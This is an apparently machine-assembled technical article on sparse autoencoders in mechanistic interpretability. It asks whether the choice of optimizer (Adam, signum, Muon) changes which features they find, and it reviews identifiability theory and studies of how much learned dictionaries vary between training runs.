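# Does the Optimizer Affect Which Features Sparse Autoencoders Find?

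## Sparse autoencoders, optimizers, and the two places where they meet

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few parts from a large set. In good cases, each part corresponds to one recognizable property of the text, such as a language or a punctuation mark. SAEs are a standard tool in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs. An optimizer is the rule for changing a network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, in response to its errors during training. Both the language model and the SAE need an optimizer.

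Engineers mostly pick optimizers for speed and stability, but the choice may also matter for interpretability. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on small language models and found a feature active almost only on apostrophes. When they removed it from the model's activations, the predicted probability of a following "s", as in "let's", fell most. Two more features covered apostrophes in other contexts, such as "we'll" and "don't". If a different optimizer would have produced different features, this division of apostrophes may come partly from the training method and not only from the model itself, and the names that researchers give to features describe the model less directly than they appear to.

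### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes an activation vector $x$ of $d$ numbers for each token. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, every layer reads from and adds to the same vector for a given token, called the residual stream. A feature is a direction in the space of these vectors that the model uses to represent some property of the input. The more strongly the property is present, the further $x$ extends along that direction.

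Single coordinates are hard to interpret because they tend to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles. For example, three features can share a two-dimensional space if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, at strength 1, projecting $x$ onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and discarding the negative values recovers the correct strengths. When the first two are active together, both at strength 1, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature appears at half its true strength. Superposition therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

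An SAE tries to undo this packing. It has $n$ units, called latents, usually many more than $d$. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, took as their baseline, an encoder computes how strongly each latent fires and a decoder adds up the results:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

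ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The vector $z$ holds the $n$ firing strengths, and $\hat{x}$ is the attempted reconstruction of $x$. Each latent has one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which decides when it fires, and one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the direction it adds when it does. The full set of decoder directions is the SAE's dictionary. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

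The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the firing strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Training could lower the penalty without producing more zeros by making every $z_i$ tiny and every decoder direction long, so Gao and colleagues rescale each direction to length 1 after every step.

The L1 penalty has a side effect: it shrinks the firing strengths that ought to be large as well. Gao and colleagues' preferred alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and imposes sparsity directly:

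$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries of its input and sets the rest to zero. "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" used it to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

Latents in large SAEs tend to stop firing during training. A latent that never fires adds nothing to the reconstruction, so the main loss gives it no gradient. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead once it has not fired for 10 million tokens, and without countermeasures they saw up to 90% of latents die. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing each latent's encoder row parallel to its decoder direction and adding a small extra loss that trains dead latents to predict the live latents' reconstruction error.

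Cunningham and colleagues assume that each activation vector is a sparse combination of unknown "ground truth" features, and they want a dictionary that contains a close match for every one of them. They cite theory and experiments in which an L1 penalty recovers the directions that generated the data. If language models fit this assumption and training succeeds, the SAE's optimizer should hardly matter, because any good optimizer would find the same dictionary, so comparing optimizers also tests the assumption.

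### Four update rules and one gradient

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the computer takes a batch of data and works out the gradient, which records for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. For a weight matrix $W$ the gradient is a matrix $G$ of the same shape. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights against it in proportion:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, G$$

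The learning rate $\eta$ sets the overall step size. Most implementations replace $G$ with a running average of gradients from recent batches, known as momentum, because the gradient from a single batch is noisy.

Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps two running averages for every weight. In the notation of most software, with $g$ for the gradient of one weight $w$, they are

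$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\, g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\, g^2$$

Both start at zero and so come out too small at first. Adam corrects for this by dividing by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ at step $t$, which gives $\hat{m}$ and $\hat{v}$, and then moves the weight:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}} + \epsilon}$$

The textbook *Gradient Descent, Stochastic Optimization, and Other Tales* (2022) gives Adam's usual defaults as $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. The denominator tracks the typical size of each weight's gradient, so multiplying all of one weight's gradients by 100 barely changes its steps. AdamW, the variant used to train most language models, also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

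Signum is a stripped-down relative. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD*, keep only the sign of the averaged gradient:

$$m \leftarrow \beta m + (1-\beta)\, g, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \mathrm{sign}(m)$$

They point out that Adam's step is roughly the mean of recent gradients divided by their root mean square, which reduces to the plain sign rule when both averages cover only a single batch. Adam and signum differ when gradients fluctuate. Suppose a weight's gradient alternates between +1 and −1. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, Adam's averaged gradient settles at about 0.05 in size while the denominator stays near 1, so Adam moves the weight by only about $0.05\eta$ per step, while signum moves it by the full $\eta$. The two optimizers also differ when gradients are zero at most steps, as they are for an SAE latent that rarely fires.

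SGD, Adam and signum can all treat a matrix as a long list of separate numbers. Muon cannot. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, designed it for the hidden layers of neural networks, whose weights form matrices. Any matrix can be written as $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, the singular value decomposition. $U$ and $V$ hold input and output directions at right angles to one another, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, the factors by which $M$ stretches each input direction on its way to an output direction. Muon averages the gradient and then throws the stretch factors away:

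$$M \leftarrow \mu M + G, \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\, U V^\top$$

The matrix $UV^\top$ is the orthogonal matrix nearest to $M$, and all its singular values equal 1.

A small example shows what each rule does. Take a gradient with rows (3, 4) and (−0.4, 0.3). The rows are at right angles and have lengths 5 and 0.5, so those are the singular values: the gradient contains one strong pattern, along the input direction (0.6, 0.8), and one pattern a tenth as strong, along (−0.8, 0.6). At the first step, before any averages have built up, the rules give the following, up to the factor $-\eta$:

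| Rule | Rows of the step | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | (3, 4) and (−0.4, 0.3) | 5 and 0.5 |
| Signum, and Adam at its first step | (1, 1) and (−1, 1) | 1.41 and 1.41 |
| Muon | (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) | 1 and 1 |

SGD keeps the 10-to-1 ratio, so the weak pattern enters the weights at a tenth of the strong one's speed. Muon gives both patterns the same speed and keeps their directions. The sign rule also evens them out here, but only by chance. If the −0.4 were 0.4, the sign rule would give a matrix of ones, with singular values 2 and 0, so the step would contain only one pattern. Muon's step would still have two singular values of 1.

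The sign rule also changes the directions. It turns (0.6, 0.8) into (1, 1), about 8 degrees away, because it acts on each coordinate separately. If the input coordinates were rotated so that the strong pattern lay on the first axis, the gradient would have rows (5, 0) and (0, 0.5), and the sign rule would give (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating these back gives Muon's rows instead of the original (1, 1) and (−1, 1). SGD and Muon give the same step with or without the rotation. Adam also depends on the axes, so it can lead a model to treat some coordinates as special.

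Each of the three steps in the table lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given size, but under a different measure of size. For SGD, size is the root of the summed squares of the entries. For the sign rule, it is the largest entry, as Bernstein and colleagues note. For Muon, it is the largest singular value, also called the spectral norm, and *Gram Newton-Schulz*, a guide to computing Muon quickly, introduces the optimizer this way.

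Computing a singular value decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates $UV^\top$ with a few matrix multiplications, the Newton–Schulz iteration. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one version, which divides $M$ by the square root of the sum of its squared entries and then repeatedly applies a polynomial that changes each singular value $\sigma$ to $3.4445\sigma - 4.7750\sigma^3 + 2.0315\sigma^5$. In the worked example, the singular values start at 0.995 and 0.0995. One round takes them to about 0.70 and 0.34, and a second to 1.11 and 0.99. Repeating this polynomial doesn't make the values converge to 1, since it maps 1 to 0.70. After eight rounds, DeepSeek therefore switches to a gentler polynomial for two more, which does make them converge to 1.

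### The model's optimizer and the SAE's optimizer

The optimizer can affect an SAE study at two stages. First, a developer trains the language model with some optimizer, which shapes the model's weights and therefore its activation vectors. Then an interpretability researcher freezes the model, collects its activation vectors and trains an SAE on them with an optimizer they choose. The two choices are independent and would distort a finding in different ways.

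If changing the SAE's optimizer changes the dictionary, the difference comes from how the SAE was trained, because the model stays the same. At most one of two conflicting dictionaries can be a complete and correct list of the model's features, and possibly neither is. Researchers can check for such differences fairly directly by measuring the angles between the two dictionaries' directions, since both sets of directions are in the same activation space.

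When the model's optimizer changes which features an SAE finds, the difference is in the model itself, not in the accuracy of the SAE. An SAE might report the features of an Adam-trained model perfectly, yet a Muon-trained model with the same architecture and data might lack them. The finding would be true of the first model, but it would be a mistake to generalize it to all language models. This effect is also harder to test than the effect of the SAE's optimizer. Two separately trained models may not use their coordinates in the same way, so the angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other may be meaningless. Researchers have to compare which texts activate the latents instead.

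There is already evidence that the model's optimizer affects its activation vectors. Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, trained small mixture-of-experts language models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Runs with the same seed started from identical weights and saw identical batches, so only the optimizer differed. In the smaller model, the vectors that reached the first router had a mean cosine similarity of about 0.4 under Muon and 0.07 under AdamW. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) The vectors for different tokens therefore had a sizeable component in common under Muon. An SAE trained on them would have to account for that component through its bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ or through latents that fire nearly all the time. However, Hernanz trained no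 SAEs, and a common component doesn't show whether the finer features differ.

### Speed, quality and identity

When someone reports that two optimizers "give different results", they may mean that one converges faster, that one reaches a better solution, or that the two produce different features. Only the last bears directly on whether a named feature is an artifact, but the other two are easily mistaken for it.

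The most familiar difference between optimizers is how fast they train. Gao and colleagues distinguish the best loss an SAE can reach on a fixed computing budget from the loss it reaches when training runs to convergence. Gradient clipping, a cap on the size of the gradient, substantially affected the fixed-budget loss of their GPT-4 SAEs but had no effect on the loss at convergence. Batch size behaved much the same way. Such changes alter the path and length of training but apparently not how good the final SAE is. They can still mislead a researcher who stops two runs after the same number of steps, because one dictionary may be fully trained and the other only half-trained.

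Quality covers anything that can be measured without interpreting the latents, such as reconstruction error at a given sparsity, the share of dead latents, or how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation vector. On that last measure, putting the 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4 reduced its performance to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. An optimizer that leaves fewer latents dead will usually do better on these measures, and it may find extra features simply because the SAE has more working latents.

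Identity refers to which features the dictionary contains. Two SAEs can have equal reconstruction error, equal sparsity and no dead latents, and still decompose the activation vectors into different features. Good scores also don't guarantee that the features are informative. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of an infinitely wide SAE with one latent active at a time, which could reconstruct every vector perfectly by spreading its directions densely over the whole space, but would reveal nothing about the model's structure.

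The same distinction applies to the language model. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that the field has judged optimizers almost entirely by speed, a habit from convex problems, where every good optimizer reaches an equally good minimum. Neural networks have many minima, and different optimizers can reach different ones. The researchers trained a small network on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, one after another, and repeated this sequence with SGD, AdamW and Shampoo. Shampoo, like Muon, treats each weight matrix as a whole. All three runs started from the same weights, and each optimizer was tuned separately. Shampoo's network ended with activation vectors that occupied fewer dimensions than the others', and it forgot less of the earlier versions.

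They present this as close to a thought experiment, and the setup is very different from a language model. The number of dimensions that activation vectors fill is also a coarse measure, since two models could have the same number and share no features. Still, the difference is qualitative, and comparing training speeds would not have revealed it.

### What people use today

Adam is the usual optimizer for SAEs, and some details of SAE training recipes exist because of it. Gao and colleagues used it with the default $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and saw no major benefit from tuning them. Their gradients were often so small that the default $\epsilon$ would have interfered, so in many runs they set it 16 times lower. They also removed the part of each decoder gradient that points along the latent's own direction. That part only changes the direction's length, which the rescaling then undoes, but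 Adam's running averages would still have included it. This step comes from Bricken and colleagues (2023), who evidently also used Adam.

Language model developers have been faster to adopt Muon. In July 2025 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI described *Kimi K2* (2025), a model with 1.04 trillion parameters that it trained with a version of Muon on 15.5 trillion tokens. Hernanz reports that by October 2026 Muon was used to train the weight matrices of most leading open mixture-of-experts models, including DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The developers say they chose it for efficiency. The Kimi team reports that Muon substantially outperforms AdamW with the same compute and data, and DeepSeek cites faster convergence and better stability.

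When the Kimi team trained a 53-billion-parameter trial model with Muon, its attention logits, the raw scores that decide how much one token draws on another, climbed past 1,000. They had seen this less often with AdamW. For the full model, they added a rule that scales down the weights that produce the scores whenever a score exceeds 100. DeepSeek avoids the problem by normalizing the vectors used to compute the scores. Both fixes change how the model computes, so comparing a released Muon model with an older AdamW one does not isolate the optimizer's effect.

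Muon doesn't train every part of a "Muon-trained" model. DeepSeek uses AdamW for the embeddings (which turn tokens into the first activation vectors), the output layer and the normalization weights. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a similar split, in which AdamW also trains the router because Muon made the router unstable early in training. The Qwen team also splits some attention matrices by attention head before orthogonalizing them, which improved the loss. With Adam, how the weights are grouped makes no difference. The models on which researchers developed SAEs, such as GPT-2 and the Pythia family, all predate Muon.

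## What the training loss leaves undecided, and how much dictionaries vary from run to run

An SAE's optimizer can affect which dictionary it learns only if several dictionaries reconstruct the activation vectors about equally well, or if training stops before it finds the best one. At least one of these conditions must often hold, because two runs with the same optimizer, model and data often give different dictionaries when only the seed changes. To show that the optimizer has an effect, a study therefore has to compare the differences between optimizers with the differences between seeds.

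### When sparse coding has only one answer

Reconstruction loss alone cannot identify individual decoder directions. In an autoencoder with purely linear latents, multiplying the latents by any invertible matrix and the decoder by its inverse leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so training recovers only the subspace that the decoder directions span. Sparsity removes most of this freedom, because multiplying sparse latents by such a matrix usually gives latents that are no longer sparse.

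*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard condition under which each activation vector has exactly one sparse code in a dictionary $D$. Every vector must combine at most $m$ features, and the spark of $D$, which is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions, must be greater than $2m$. If two different codes $z$ and $z'$ gave the same vector, then $D(z - z')$ would be zero. Since $z - z'$ has at most $2m$ nonzero entries, some set of at most $2m$ directions would be linearly dependent, which contradicts the condition on the spark.

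That argument takes the dictionary as known, but Hillar and Sommer proved in 2015 that the dictionary can be unique too. If the spark condition holds, and noise-free data contain enough samples of enough different feature combinations, then any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs the data with $m$ active latents is the true one, up to the order and scale of the latents. Neither exception matters for interpretation, because reordering only changes index numbers, and a longer decoder direction with a smaller firing strength gives the same output. Wang and colleagues note that a random Gaussian dictionary satisfies the spark condition with high probability.

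In the earlier example of three features 120 degrees apart in a plane, the condition fails if two features can be active at once. Any two of the directions are independent but all three together are not, so the spark is 3 and the guarantee covers only $m = 1$. Every vector in the plane lies between two neighbouring directions and is a sum of positive multiples of them. This remains true if we rotate all three directions together by any angle. All the resulting dictionaries allow perfect reconstruction with two active latents, so we cannot use reconstruction and sparsity to tell them apart, however much data we have.

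Real SAEs miss the theorem's conditions in several ways. The theorem requires exact reconstruction, but in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) trained SAEs on two layers of the small language model Pythia-70M that left about 11% and 16% of the variance unexplained. Li also derives how quickly uniqueness weakens as error grows. If two sparse codes both reconstruct a vector $x$ to within a fraction $\tau$ of its length, they can differ by at most $2\tau \lVert x \rVert / \sigma$. Here $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of the directions involved, and it falls toward zero as those directions approach linear dependence. Leaving 11% of the variance unexplained corresponds to a $\tau$ of about 0.33. The codes could then differ by two thirds of the length of $x$ even if the directions were perpendicular, where $\sigma = 1$, and at $\sigma = 0.5$ the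 bound rules out almost nothing.

The number of latents is another problem, because nobody knows how many features a language model has. An SAE with too few latents must leave some features out or merge them. Dense features, which are active on a large share of tokens, violate the assumption that only a few features are active at once. Strongly correlated features violate the assumption that features appear in varied combinations. If two features always fire together in the same proportion, a single latent for their sum reconstructs them as well as two separate latents would, and is sparser. The spark condition also can't be verified for large dictionaries in general, because computing the spark is NP-hard.

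*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that, as the data grow, an SAE trained on a random part of the data approaches the same dictionary as one trained on all of it, provided four conditions hold. Both runs must minimize the same objective. The average loss on each sample must converge to the loss on the whole population. Training must come close to the minimum. All minimizers must contain the same features, up to reordering. If only the last condition fails, the optimizer may determine which of several dictionaries with equal loss training finds. If training falls short of the minimum, the optimizer may also determine which higher-loss dictionary results.

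### Errors that the loss rewards

A perfect optimizer would still return the wrong features if they had a lower loss than the true ones. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this happens when an SAE is too sparse. The paper compares SAEs with different values of L0, the average number of latents that fire per token. Its synthetic data contain 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between firings and 11 features active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the true features. One with an L0 of 18 learned many of them correctly but also learned some mixtures of features, while in one with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture.

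An SAE built directly from the true features and restricted to the same L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 4.88, while the trained SAE with its mixed latents reached 2.73. Minimising the loss therefore favours the mixed dictionary over the true features.

A small calculation shows why mixing features in one latent can reduce the squared error. Suppose a feature $f_0$ is active on 40% of all tokens, always at strength 1, and the SAE's bias already supplies this average of 0.4. On the tokens where the latent for another feature, $f_1$, fires, $f_0$ is active 70% of the time, but the sparsity limit leaves no latent free for it. If the $f_1$ latent adds only $f_1$, the squared error along $f_0$ is $0.7 \times 0.6^2 + 0.3 \times 0.4^2 = 0.30$. If it also adds 0.3 of $f_0$, the total matches the average of 0.7 for these tokens, and the error falls to $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$.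 If $f_0$ were active on only 10% of these tokens, the best addition would be −0.3.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that latents picked up positive components of correlated features and negative components of anticorrelated ones. In one experiment with five features, two active on average, they started an SAE at the true solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents moved away from the true solution, so a bad starting point or a poor local minimum cannot be the cause. In such a case, an optimizer that minimizes the loss more effectively gives a less accurate dictionary, and two optimizers can produce the same wrong dictionary.

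Experiments on the language model Gemma-2-2B suggest that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. If so, the problem also affects optimizer comparisons, because an L1 penalty doesn't set L0 directly. Two optimizers may therefore reach different L0 values and mix features to different degrees. A fair comparison has to match L0 as well as the penalty.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark that is larger and less tidy than the toy data, shows a similar gap between training loss and recovery of the true features. Its data have 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. Some features are common and most are rare, many form hierarchies (a "golden retriever" feature can fire only if "dog" does), and their firings are correlated. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, so it cannot give every feature its own latent.

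None of the five SAE types they tested scored perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs, which also have to reconstruct each vector using only the first part of the dictionary, matched the true features best, even though their overall reconstruction was poor. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the next, improved their reconstruction by exploiting chance overlaps between feature directions, without learning the features. The data were built to satisfy the linear assumptions behind SAEs, so recovering features from language models is unlikely to be easier.

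### Errors of the search

SAE losses are not convex, so training can also settle in a poor local minimum. Proving this requires a better dictionary that the same kind of SAE could have used. Wang and colleagues provide one in a synthetic test with 100 features in 80 dimensions and five features active per sample. Ordinary TopK SAEs reached a mean squared error of 0.0257, while SAEs trained with an added ordering constraint reached 0.0073. The constraint should only restrict the choice of solutions, so the ordinary SAEs should have been able to reach the lower error too. The ordered SAEs were also closer to the true directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.48 for the ordinary ones.

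This result surprised the researchers, and it didn't hold in a second synthetic setup, where the ordered SAEs had the higher error. It still shows that search errors can be large. Neither similar losses nor agreement between runs shows that training has found the right features. In the first setup, the ordinary SAEs' losses had a standard deviation of only 0.0008 between seeds, yet all of them were far from the best achievable, and the SAEs' dictionaries resembled one another (0.57) more than they resembled the true one (0.48).

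For language models the true features are unknown, so the two kinds of error are harder to separate. A useful test is to start training from a candidate dictionary. If the latents stay where they are, the candidate is at least a local minimum that other runs may have missed. If they move away while the loss falls, a different dictionary has lower loss.

### How to measure dictionary overlap

Two SAEs may contain the same latents in a different order, so a comparison has to pair them up first. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use a method that many later studies adopted. It starts from the cosine similarity between every decoder direction in one SAE and every decoder direction in the other. Suppose SAEs A and B have three latents each, with these similarities:

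| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Matching each latent in A to its closest latent in B would not be one-to-one, because A1 and A2 are both closest to B1. The algorithm pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.00, compared with 1.60 for pairing them in order. With a threshold of 0.7, the pairs at 0.75 and 0.85 count as matches and the pair at 0.40 does not, so the dictionary overlap is two thirds.

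Paulo and Belrose repeat the procedure with the encoder vectors. They call a latent shared only if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7. If the encoder similarities for the three pairs above were 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, only A1 would qualify, and the overlap would drop to one third.

With a cosine threshold of 0.7, two "shared" directions can differ by as much as 46 degrees. Even so, chance would almost never produce such a match. In 512 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 16,384 others would have a cosine below 0.2. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same share of matches when they dropped one-to-one matching and let each latent take its closest partner. The threshold and the encoder requirement matter more, so overlap percentages from different studies are not directly comparable.

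### What changes when only the seed changes

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on a middle layer of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

Training more SAEs continued to produce new latents. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, an average of about 35% of each SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored high on an automated test, but its closest match in another run fired on something unrelated. A researcher with only one SAE could not tell that this latent depended on the seed.

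Overlap fell when the dictionary had more latents or when more latents could fire at once, and it rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more from run to run than TopK SAEs did. Earlier studies had reported over 90% shared latents on GPT-2, but they used ReLU SAEs and smaller dictionaries.

In the largest seed study so far, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that each latent reappears in another run, rather than just checking whether two SAEs share it. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, using the same activation vectors in the same order. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. Latents reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs on average, but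 few were near that average. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of runs ("stable"), and about 10% in at most 5% ("unstable").

They then compared SAE types on the same layer. "Active latents" is the average number of latents that fire per token, and JumpReLU is an SAE variant in which each latent has its own learned firing threshold.

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
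|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

At about 60 active latents, ReLU is much more stable than TopK but reconstructs less accurately. ReLU is still more stable when the two reconstruct about equally well. The ReLU SAE needs 91 active latents to explain almost the same variance as the TopK SAE with 32, but 76% of its latents are stable, against 62% for TopK. An optimizer effect on one SAE type may therefore not carry over to another, because their losses differ in how tightly they constrain which features are learned.

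### Unstable latents in reproducible subspaces

The 10% of latents that almost never reappear matter less to the model than their number suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effects of removing random groups of stable and unstable latents. Because unstable latents fire less than half as often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones), the researchers removed four times as many of them. Removing the stable latents still harmed both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far more.

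Stable and unstable latents also tend to represent different things. Explanations mention substrings for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, and phrases for 4% of unstable latents and 32% of stable ones. Latents for word fragments and punctuation are therefore more likely to be specific to one run than latents for constructions or topics.

Even so, unstable latents have structure. Their directions occupy fewer dimensions than those of stable latents, and the subspace they span in one run approximates the corresponding subspace in another well. Different runs appear to cover the same region of activation space but divide it differently, like the rotated dictionaries in the plane.

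Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a shared two-dimensional plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the runs found similar subspaces for them. This shows that crowding into a small subspace can produce unstable latents, but not that it explains every unstable latent in GPT-2.

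They also ran a version of the test that starts from a candidate dictionary, a new SAE built from the latents that reappeared most often across many runs. After brief training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, so stable dictionaries need not be much worse. But further training moved some of its latents toward less reproducible directions, which suggests that at least part of the instability comes from the loss and not from runs that got stuck.

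Paulo and Belrose, by contrast, attribute the differences between seeds to many local optima. Their explanation is compatible with the subspace explanation, and Li's runs show why the two are hard to tell apart. Across eight SAEs on one layer of Pythia-70M, the unexplained variance ranged only from 10.90% to 10.94%, although most of their directions differed. This could happen if many dictionaries were equally good, or if all eight runs had stopped in different but equally poor minima, as the ordinary SAEs in Wang and colleagues' synthetic test apparently did.

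### Data order and the amount of data

A seed can control both the initial weights and the order of the training data. Li partly separated the two. Six of the eight runs differed in both, while the other two started with identical weights and were trained on the same data in different orders. All eight were TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and $k = 32$, trained with Adam on 200 million activation vectors.

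Li counts a latent as matched if its closest decoder direction in the other SAE has an absolute cosine above 0.9, a much stricter threshold than 0.7, and does not require one-to-one pairs. The overlap was 19.8% between runs with different initial weights and 30.0% between two runs that shared initial weights and differed only in data order. Changing the data order alone was therefore enough to leave 70% of the latents unmatched. Dead latents cannot explain the difference, because no run had more than three at any recorded checkpoint.

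During training, the runs with different initial weights slowly became more alike, while the pair with shared initial weights became less alike. After 200 million vectors, the two overlaps still differed by ten percentage points, so the initial weights still had an effect. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because there was only one data-order pair.

Li also asked whether the unmatched latents were really absent from the other run. Li could approximate 71% of the decoder directions by combining up to 32 directions from another run, typically five, as accurately as a single match at a cosine of 0.9. Almost none could be approximated this way after Li randomly rotated the other run's dictionary. This agrees with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that much of what one run represents with a single latent is spread over several latents in another.

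More data makes dictionaries more reproducible, up to a point. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with between 5 million and 50 million tokens and used Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion to match each one's latents with those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK, which applies the TopK limit to a whole batch instead of each token, the share of matched latents rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For ReLU SAEs it rose from 28% to 47% over the same range. Reconstruction quality was already close to the reference at the smaller budgets, so a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that the dictionary has stopped changing.

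These figures measure agreement with one longer run, not between seeds. The runs probably also shared their initial weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched latents have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the initial weights were different. Runs with different initial weights might agree less.

More data alone does not seem to remove the variation between runs. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data for their TopK SAEs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. The share of stable latents was still rising slowly.

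### Attempts to make dictionaries reproducible

If the loss leaves too much undecided, one remedy is to add a term to it. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) added an L2 penalty, a small constant times the sum of the squared weights, to TopK SAEs on a version of Pythia-70M. The decoder directions had a fixed length, so the penalty affected only the encoder. Across three seeds, the penalty raised the share of living latents that met the strict criterion from under 2% to about 35%.

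Most of the latents died, however, with about 1,700 of 16,384 surviving at $k = 40$. Of these survivors, 35% is about 600 latents, while 2% of the full dictionary would be about 330, so the number of reproducible latents rose much less than their share did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with some 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they did not train one. Their starting share of under 2% is also far below the 42% that Paulo and Belrose measured on Pythia-160M, so the gain might be smaller in SAEs that were more reproducible to begin with.

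Wang and colleagues try to give the latents a fixed order. Their ordered SAE reconstructs each vector from the first latent, the first two, the first three and so on, and training minimizes a weighted average of the reconstruction errors. This pushes the most useful latents to the front. They prove that if the spark condition holds and the features occur with different frequencies, the best solution is the true dictionary in order of frequency.

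The proof rules out reordering the latents, but Hungarian matching already ignores order, so any improvement in overlap must come from changes to the search or to which dictionary has the lowest loss. On Gemma-2-2B, across seeds, the ordered SAEs had a more consistent latent order and more similar early latents than Matryoshka SAEs. But their average similarity over the whole dictionary of 4,096 latents was lower.

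### What an optimizer comparison has to beat

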